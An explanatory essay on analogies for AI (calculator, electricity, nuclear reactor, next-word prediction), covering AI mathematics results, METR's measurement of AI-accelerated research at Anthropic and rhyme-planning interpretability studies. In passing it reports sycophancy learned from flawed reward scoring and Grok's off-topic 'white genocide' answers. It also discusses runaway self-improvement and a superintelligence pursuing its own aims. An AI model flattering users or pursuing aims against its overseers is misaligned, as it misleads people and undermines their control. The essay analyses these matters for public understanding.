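*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Its researchers had a small model multiply six-digit numbers in base 7, a number system that uses only the digits 0 to 6. The model's first answer was right 14 percent of the time, but within 32 attempts it solved 84 percent of the problems. If every problem had had the same 14 percent chance on every attempt, the share solved would have been

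$$1 - (1 - 0.14)^{32} \approx 0.99.$$

The actual figure is lower, so luck explains only part of the result. Some problems must have been much harder for the model than others, and it never solved about one in six of the problems.

A developer can turn the randomness off, and the model will then nearly always give the same answer to the same question. But a small change in the numbers can still turn a right answer into a wrong one, according to *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to be higher for numbers that were more common in the training text. Someone who tries a new calculator on five sums can reasonably trust it with a sixth, but five correct answers from a model without a tool are weaker evidence, because the sixth sum may involve less common numbers.

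### Machines that fumbled sums and proved theorems

In July 2023, Calvin Liang built CalcGPT, a joke calculator that runs on an old language model. Willison later noted that it came with an artist's statement praising its slowness and errors. A sensible person could have concluded that a machine this bad at arithmetic would be no use to mathematicians for a very long time.

That conclusion held for about two years. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began to try them. Early in 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group Epoch AI that an Olympiad gold medal was a pretty good baseline for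 what to expect from the best systems. By July 2026 Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described highly significant research contributions that AI systems had made on their own.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from one unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the collection in *On mass-produced math* and found that it fully solves 63 percent of the problems and settles special cases of another 27 percent. One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, makes the stronger claim that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, proved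 it with the help of the company's internal Claude models.

In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems. djbinder thinks nothing like this has happened before in the history of science (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). OpenAI's collection alone includes 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 results (21 percent) as counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, so the model was not mainly searching for those.

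No calculator has done anything like this, so the comparison badly understates what AI can do. It also overstates AI's reliability, even within the same set of papers. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse), and the other two depended on it. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they say is normal in advanced mathematics.

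Most attempts failed altogether. The model fully solved roughly 6 percent of the 4,000 or so problems OpenAI had given it. That rate is astonishing for problems that mathematicians had not been able to solve, though it would be hopeless for a calculator. Reports of AI's successes don't always include the success rate. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, each costing less than $2,000, Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

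A fallible system can be so useful in mathematics partly because proofs are easier to check than to find. OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and 42 percent of the results were completely checked this way. With a reliable checker, someone can discard the bad attempts and keep the good one, so a system that is right once in 32 tries may be good enough. No such checker exists for a legal summary or a medical question, and the user normally acts on the first answer.

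### Jagged performance

Researchers call an AI system "jagged" when it is strong at some tasks but weak at others that people would expect to be easier, so the label depends partly on people's expectations. A calculator's abilities are also extremely uneven, since it divides perfectly but cannot read a shopping list. People don't call it jagged because they know where its abilities end, and the keys show most of what it can do.

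Anthony Bucci made this objection to "calculator for words" in late 2023, and Willison added it to the original post. A calculator has a well-defined set of uses, and people understand what its keys do. A chatbot has an empty box where users can type anything, so they have to work out what it can do from what they have seen it do.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 examples of these judgments.

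For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The pattern of changes was sensible by human standards. A wrong answer on chemistry lowered their confidence about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not affect their view of the model's arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model on the survey to predict such changes. Its predicted chance of a revision averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. Failing at something easy seemed to change people's estimates more than succeeding at it. A person who reasons like this and sees a chatbot get a multiplication wrong will expect little from it in research mathematics.

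The opposite error can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries both gives the first only arithmetic and the second all three kinds of problem, naturally assuming that anyone who can do multivariable calculus can do single-variable calculus. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model gets a third of its questions wrong, while the first gets none wrong.

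To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored eight of them by how well people's expectations matched their answers. Let $y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $b$ be the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that it will. The score for that question, before the researchers rescale the average to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b).$$

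The model gets credit for confidence when it is right and for doubt when it is wrong. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the credit for doubt counts. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so a user with $\alpha = 1$ needs to be 50 percent sure and one with $\alpha = 99$ needs to be 99 percent sure.

With the 50 percent user, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the worst (0.466). With the 99 percent user, GPT-4 came last (0.379) and Alpaca came first (0.392). GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, but its successes also led people to expect others that did not follow. Llama-2, another of the eight, worked out an economic quantity and then failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also kept track of which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed an almost identical one.

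The reversal is real but small, and the beliefs in this part of the study came from the trained predictor, not new participants. Each belief was based on a single earlier answer, while a regular user sees hundreds. All eight models are now old, and people may have learned better habits since, as the researchers expected. The argument about the two calculus models does not depend on these details. It applies whenever a system makes mistakes where people don't check for them, and comparing a system to a calculator encourages people not to check its arithmetic.

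### Harmless, and idle until used

A calculator can hurt someone only if a person acts on its answer. The same is true of a chatbot that has no tools, but its answers can matter much more. Willison notes that a few days before OpenAI's announcement in August 2026, Anthropic had reported using Claude to discover weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret. Even a system that did only mathematics could therefore be dangerous if someone misused it.

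The expectation that AI stays idle is true of a language model in a narrow sense, since the model computes nothing until software sends it text. In an agent, that text usually comes from the software that carries out the model's commands rather than from a person, so a single request can set off a long run of work. A calculator finishes almost as soon as the user presses a key, while OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service.

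## Power plants: a public utility and a dangerous reactor

People who compare AI to a power plant are usually making a claim about society, because a power plant supplies a whole region, while a crane or a calculator serves one user at a time. Some are thinking of electricity as a public utility, which somebody else generates for everyone to use and which changed the world over several decades. Others are thinking of a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction can get out of control in seconds. Listeners will expect to have plenty of time to adapt or almost none, depending on which of these they picture.

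### Intelligence on a meter

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in talks around 2017. Electricity had changed almost every industry a century earlier, and Ng expected AI to do the same. Maas's *AI is Like…* lists the phrase as a "generally enabling technology", alongside comparisons with fire and the internal combustion engine. A listener can correctly predict from the phrase that AI will be used in banks, farms and hospitals, but not what it will do there.

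Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared selling AI to selling electricity. In 2025 he wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach, and in 2026 he spoke of people buying intelligence on a meter, as they buy power or water. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had promised in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter, but that generation still pays for its electricity.

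AI companies commonly charge software developers by the token, much as power companies charge by the kilowatt-hour. But a kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station it came from, while a million tokens from a weak model cannot replace a million from a strong one. A customer who took the comparison literally would choose a supplier on price alone. In many countries, a power company must also serve everyone in its area at prices that a regulator approves. A critic of the AI companies could accept the comparison and ask for the same rules, which a seller who used the word "utility" may not have intended.

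Electricity also has no skills of its own. The maker of a washing machine, not the power company, decides what the current does inside it. An AI model comes with skills, so if the supplier switches to a new model, a product built on the old one may start to behave differently even though the product's maker has changed nothing.

### Forty years to rebuild a factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, worked out the most careful version of the electricity comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They offer their view as a description of AI today, a forecast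 for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, such as language models, developing products that use those methods, and deciding to adopt the products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital may have to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures to use it.

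In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan gives the electrification of factories as the historical precedent. Electric motors existed by the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s, according to a wiki summary also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large motor and left everything else where it was, but productivity improved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building and managers who thought differently about production.

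The slides suggest that AI was at a similar stage in its first years of wide use. About 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan puts the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges imply that each hour of work with AI produced about a quarter of an hour's extra work. That is a respectable gain, but it hardly shows in the whole economy while people use AI for so few hours.

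Radiology fits the pattern too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously overtake them. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. One hospital group is weak evidence about the whole profession, but a listener who expected slow change would have predicted this case more accurately than Hinton did.

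In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor et al., 2026) sorts opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. In their view, many heads of AI companies see only the potential, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology down. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and demand that AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

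Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One person says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and another answers that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues think the second person is right about the obstacle but should also ask whether people can make trials faster while keeping them safe. On this view, the forty years that factories took depended on what owners and engineers did, and a society that reformed its institutions could absorb AI sooner.

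The restatement also differs somewhat from the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to AI far beyond human ability, and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. The new piece says that AI will probably keep improving quickly, and it describes plans for regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research. A lay listener could easily miss this combination of fast technology and slow effects, because "AI is like electricity, which took decades" suggests that the technology itself will develop slowly.

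Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote the Prospect article, largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but objects to the word "normal", because it suggests that AI behaves in ways we understand. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, probably because someone had changed its standing instructions. Power stations fail in many ways, but none of them resembles this. A few months later, the first heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) was "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". That answers Zuckerman's objection, but it also implies that readers had taken the word in its ordinary sense.

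A more basic objection concerns workers. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison, because when machines replaced physical labour, people could move to mental work. If machines take over mental work as well, it is unclear where people would move next. A listener can learn from electrification how long firms take to reorganise around a new source of power, but not what happens to workers in this case, because the reorganised firms still needed people to do the thinking.

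### Chicago, 1942

The reactor comparison comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns about superintelligence. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, explains in a review that they describe several "curses" that make some engineering projects unusually hard, with examples from space probes and nuclear reactors. The book's website has an account of the first reactor, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*.

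Enrico Fermi's team built that reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, from 45,000 blocks of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Young men who had dropped out of high school and were waiting for the draft did much of the stacking. The reactor had no concrete containment building. On 2 December 1942, Fermi ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing roughly 16,000-fold before he shut the reactor down.

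Fermi knew what would happen because he understood the chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The multiplication factor $k$ is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. If a generation lasts $l$ seconds, then $t$ seconds multiply the power by

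$$k^{t/l}.$$

Suppose that $k$ is 1.001, a tenth of a percent above the steady level, and that a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. One second then contains 10,000 generations, and

$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000.$$

No operator could react in time to a reactor whose power grew 22,000-fold in a second. Real reactors are manageable because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come late. They do not leave the nucleus when it splits but emerge from the fragments some time afterwards. Denker (2021), in *Nuclear Reactions*, puts the typical time at about 100 microseconds for prompt neutrons in a reactor of this general kind, and at 13 seconds for delayed ones. The delayed neutrons are rare, but they wait so long that they dominate the average:

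$$0.9935 \times 0.0001 + 0.0065 \times 13 \approx 0.085 \text{ seconds}.$$

That leaves about 12 generations in a second, and $1.001^{12} \approx 1.012$, so the power grows by a little over 1 percent a second. This estimate is crude because it uses a single average. A fuller calculation that treats quickly and slowly decaying fragments separately gives a rate closer to 2 percent. At either rate, someone has time to push a control rod back in.

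Denker says he is no expert, but the Chicago reactor provides a rough check. Fermi ran it at $k = 1.0006$. With an average wait of 0.085 seconds, its power should have doubled about every 100 seconds, which is reasonably close to the recorded two minutes.

The margin is thin because the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction growing without the delayed ones once $k$ rises more than about 0.65 percent above 1. At $k = 1.0075$, for example, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by $1.0075 \times 0.9935 \approx 1.001$ in each generation, and the power again grows more than ten-thousandfold a second until heat wrecks the reactor. The website describes this as the margin between a reactor and a "nuclear explosion", which may make a lay reader picture a mushroom cloud. The fuel in an ordinary power reactor is too dilute to explode like a bomb, but heat and steam can still blow the reactor apart, as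 they did at Chernobyl in 1986.

### What corresponds to a neutron

A reactor resembles AI in its feedback, since neutrons release more neutrons and AI systems help researchers build better AI systems. Electricity has no close equivalent. Engineers worked under electric light and tested equipment with electric current, but they designed each new generator themselves.

Feedback need not run away, though, and the reactor comparison makes this clear if the speaker tells all of it. Suppose that an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement $k$ times as large, which produces another, and so on. The total is

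$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

If $k$ is a half, the total is 2, so AI has doubled the value of the original improvement and the process fades out. The sum grows without limit only if $k$ is 1 or more. In Chicago, a value below 1 meant "a warm pile of bricks". Someone who has heard only that AI is beginning to improve AI does not know which case applies, and may well assume the alarming one.

The website adds an imaginary argument set in a world where nobody understands the bricks. Simplicio says that every such process eventually hits a limit, and that scientists can't agree where the danger begins. Salviati answers that a bullet has a maximum speed too, and that disagreement among experts about the threshold is a reason to stop adding bricks. He is right that a process can have a limit and still be dangerous, which people often overlook. But the dialogue benefits from hindsight, because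 every reader already knows that uranium can undergo a runaway chain reaction. Yeast in dough also multiplies exponentially, and Simplicio's argument would be sensible if the dialogue were about bread. A listener needs evidence about AI itself to know whether it is more like uranium or yeast.

The best candidates for the role of delayed neutrons in AI research are its slow steps, such as training runs that last for months, experiments that have to wait for computers, and data centres that take years to build. These steps give people time to notice what is happening. Like delayed neutrons, they set the pace only as long as the process cannot sustain itself without them. If AI systems could keep improving one another on existing computers through better methods alone, the slow construction of data centres would no longer hold them back.

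The two sides disagree on roughly this point. Narayanan says in his slides that adoption limits how fast innovation can happen, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades of driving. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the 2025 essay, reframes this as a question of whether highly advanced AI can be developed inside a laboratory. If it can, the feedback loop may run much faster than the world outside; otherwise hospitals and factories are part of the loop and slow it down.

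The comparison fails most clearly on how well the builders understand what they are building. Fermi had equations with measured values and could calculate beforehand how far to pull the rod. No equation gives the level of ability at which an AI system becomes dangerous. Developers have formulas that predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but these don't predict what it will be able to do or how it will behave. Adler makes the same contrast with reactors, and Yudkowsky and Soares insist on it, arguing that understanding kept Chicago safe in 1942 and that AI developers have far less of it.

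The lack of equations for AI is therefore a reason for more caution, but it also makes any forecast less certain. A lay listener is likely to assume that AI has a critical point and that some physicist has roughly calculated it, because both are true of reactors. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that AI may have such a point and that, if it does, developers might pass it without knowing.

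Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the comparison has other gaps, and answer "Yes" to the title question of *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, also on the book's website. Some differences make AI easier to handle. A reactor's designer cannot choose the laws of physics, while people who really understood AI could choose a great deal about how a system thinks. Most of the differences make AI harder to handle. When a nuclear plant explodes, people elsewhere survive and can learn from it. The reactor comparison also leaves out the book's main fear, a system that pursues its own aims, because a nuclear device has no aims and makes no plans.

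### A measurement from inside an AI company

Until recently, both sides had to argue about feedback mostly in the abstract. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (R&D means research and development). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data on models, computing and staff numbers and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment for the work.

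Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

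A faster pace alone does not show feedback, since a company can also speed up by buying more computers or finding a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an earlier speed-up that seems to have come from "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the recent change at Anthropic. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot properly check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

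News reports had to fit all this into a sentence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens its summary by stating that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. The sentence is fairly accurate, but it leaves out the words "well-specified tasks", and defenders of the electricity comparison base much of their case on that limit.

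Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the finding is much more serious than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubled pace how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year, total progress was two units. If the total doubles to four while computing still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers are improving them three times as fast.

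Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI has not made it more plentiful. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the estimate to about ten, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside the company. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

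The factor of two comes from measurements, while the factor of ten depends on the model, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. The staff's figure is an informal judgement about their own work, so it supports the factor of ten only weakly. Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it keeps compounding depends on whether $k$ exceeds 1. A steady pace of twice the old one would be a large effect of AI on AI research, but a chain reaction requires the pace to keep rising. METR's data cover about a year at the faster pace. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so a chain reaction is possible, but this doesn't show that one has begun.

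Kapoor and colleagues reply to forecasts of this kind that most tests of AI's progress towards improving itself use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They also expect organisations to limit the effects of AI even if its abilities advance quickly. METR's assessment is not evidence against that, because METR measured what models can do and not their effects in places such as hospitals or factories.

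The assessment is more critical of the idea that slow adoption of AI elsewhere will hold back progress inside AI companies. An AI company can adopt AI in its own work, with fewer regulations, customers and old habits in the way than a hospital has. In the electricity comparison, Anthropic is like a factory that makes the new electric motors, and it seems to have rebuilt itself around them in about a year.

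Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for this. The threshold is met when progress is going, or the company expects it to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Cotra thought the company had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Fermi could say in advance which pull of the rod would start the reaction, but Anthropic and its outside reviewers were still working out months later whether the company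 had crossed its threshold.

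## The account that AI only predicts the next word

The sentence "AI only predicts the next word" describes how a language model produces text and is close to literally true, whereas comparing AI to a crane or a power plant leaves the listener to work out which features carry over. Even so, people who accept the sentence draw very different conclusions about what AI can do, and most of the disagreement comes from the word "only".

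### How a model learns to predict

The claim that AI only predicts the next word refers to pre-training, which Boris the Brave's blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* explains clearly. Developers split existing text into pairs, each containing a stretch of text and the token that follows it. The model receives the stretch and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this tens of trillions of times.

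Suppose the training text contains "She drank the hot coffee". To keep things simple, suppose too that each word is one token and that the model considers only three words after "She drank the hot". It gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.3 and "soup" 0.2. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true word:

$$-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20.$$

The penalty would have been 0 if the model had given "coffee" a probability of 100%, and about 4.6 if it had given it only 1%. The penalty is therefore largest when the model gives nearly all the probability to wrong words.

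The model calculates its probabilities from a raw score for each word, and the procedure can calculate which direction to adjust each score. The adjustment is 1 minus the word's probability for the true word, and the negative of the word's probability for every other word. The table multiplies these adjustments by 0.5, a far larger step than real training would take.

| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
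|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.39 |
| coffee | 0.30 | +0.35 | 0.43 |
| soup | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The penalty for "coffee" has now fallen from 1.20 to about 0.85. In a real model, the procedure changes the scores only indirectly, by changing the billions of numbers from which the model calculates them, so training on one sentence about coffee also slightly changes the model's predictions for other text.

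Another sentence in the training text may continue with "tea", which shifts the model's probabilities the other way. Over many sentences, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows. Training therefore rewards matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If people often repeat a false claim, a good predictor will give that claim a high probability.

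A model cannot predict the next token just by counting which tokens followed the same passage in its training text. With 50,000 tokens there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible sequences of four, hundreds of thousands of times more than a training text of ten trillion tokens could contain, and real contexts run to thousands of tokens. Nearly every long passage is new, so the model has to rely on regularities such as grammar, facts and arithmetic. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, stresses how demanding this can be, as does Barak's example of the physics papers. A model could reliably predict a physicist's answer to a new question only by reasoning about physics as well as the physicist does, though this does not mean that any particular model predicts that well.

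The finished model writes by adding one likely token after another, and nearly all chatbots write in this way, however their developers trained them.

### Scoring whole answers

A model with only pre-training continues text and does not treat a question as a request. Kelsey Piper demonstrates this in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Given "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued as if mid-sentence, inventing a president who had resigned under fire. Piper admits that GPT-2 is weak, and the example exaggerates the effect of having only pre-training, since larger pre-trained models often answer correctly if the prompt looks like a quiz with a few answers filled in.

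To make a chatbot, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of matching existing text, and each answer gets a score as a whole. For manners and helpfulness, the score usually comes from a second model trained to imitate people's preferences. For mathematics or programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the result is right or the software passes its tests.

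In one common version, the model attempts the same problem eight times, and a checker gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The procedure adjusts the scores of tokens much as it did with "coffee", but multiplies each adjustment by this difference, which is negative for a wrong attempt. Every token in a right attempt therefore becomes more likely, including those in any pointless remark, and every token in a wrong attempt becomes less likely. Over many problems, the effects on pointless remarks roughly cancel out, while habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result, become stronger.

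Both stages adjust the model in a similar way, but toward different targets. In pre-training, "coffee" is correct because somebody wrote it. In reinforcement learning, a token counts as good if it belongs to an answer that scored well, even if nobody has ever written such an answer. A model can therefore become better than the people whose text it learned from, at least on tasks that developers can score. It can also learn bad habits if the scoring is flawed. For example, if the people who compare answers prefer to be told they are right, the model will learn to agree with them.

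After this training the model still gives probabilities for the next token, but they no longer estimate how existing text would continue. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a dirty joke, where the most likely last word in ordinary text may be a swear word, but a chatbot that developers have trained not to swear will often give a different punchline.

### What the public thinks a chatbot does

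In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. Their published analysis concentrated on attitudes, but they released the data, and Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) breaks down the answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
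| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The survey scored only the guessing answer as correct. Regular users did no better than other respondents, with 27 percent choosing the guessing answer and 44 percent choosing the database.

The answer scored as correct is a simplification, since it describes pre-training and leaves out what reinforcement learning changes. Someone who knew about both stages might have hesitated over it. The database answer is also understandable, because many chatbots can search the web and some people have watched one look something up, although the model still composes the reply. The 28 percent is therefore a poor measure of how many people understand chatbots. But the script and hidden-writer answers are plainly wrong, and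 more than a quarter of the public chose one of them.

On a separate question about how AI systems learn to write, 39 percent said that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33 percent that programmers wrote down rules, and 23 percent that people typed in answers to millions of questions. When asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate, 51 percent knew that it means making things up, and 21 percent thought it means creating images in its mind. This question partly tests vocabulary, because a person may know that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it.

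Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database trust it too much. The survey did not test this, but it is a reasonable guess, because chatbots invent references more often than databases contain wrong entries. Hearing that a chatbot guesses words would correct a mistake that nearly half the public makes. The writers who attack the phrase are mostly thinking of a smaller audience that has heard it often and concluded that AI cannot amount to much.

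### A rhyme chosen before the line

People who hear that a model predicts the next word may assume that it doesn't prepare for later words. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of this assumption on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

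The researchers used a tool that separates the model's activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

A pattern may be present without affecting anything, so the researchers changed it. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The words in the middle of the line also changed, which suggests that the model had been writing towards its ending. They then added a chosen word in 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word in 70 percent of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the tool missed some or because the model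 does not always plan.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the discovery as contradicting the belief that such models are sophisticated autocomplete. It contradicts what many people infer from that belief, but it fits how pre-training works. A model that already expects "rabbit" can more easily predict the words "His hunger was like a". Boris the Brave points out that training adjusts the calculations on each token to help with all the later tokens, not just the next one. Learning to predict the next word can therefore teach a model to prepare for words further on.

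Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic does not release the model itself. In 2026 several researchers looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download, with mixed results.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reported the most positive result on planning in *What's the plan?*, which tested 23 models. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a poem's first line. One model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before the change and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, even in models with only a billion adjustable numbers.

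That conclusion may be too strong. Their change often worked best on the last word of the first line, which the model has to rhyme with. A model that improvised would also end its line differently if someone altered its record of that word. The changes in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which an internal pattern counts as planning only if it causes the model to write both a later word and the words that lead up to it. Their first test required only a very short plan. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". The smallest models they tested always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion adjustable numbers, correctly chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time, and did worse when the researchers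 switched off its features for "accountant". In rhyming couplets, though, the same family of models often picked out a rhyme early but seldom wrote words that led up to it.

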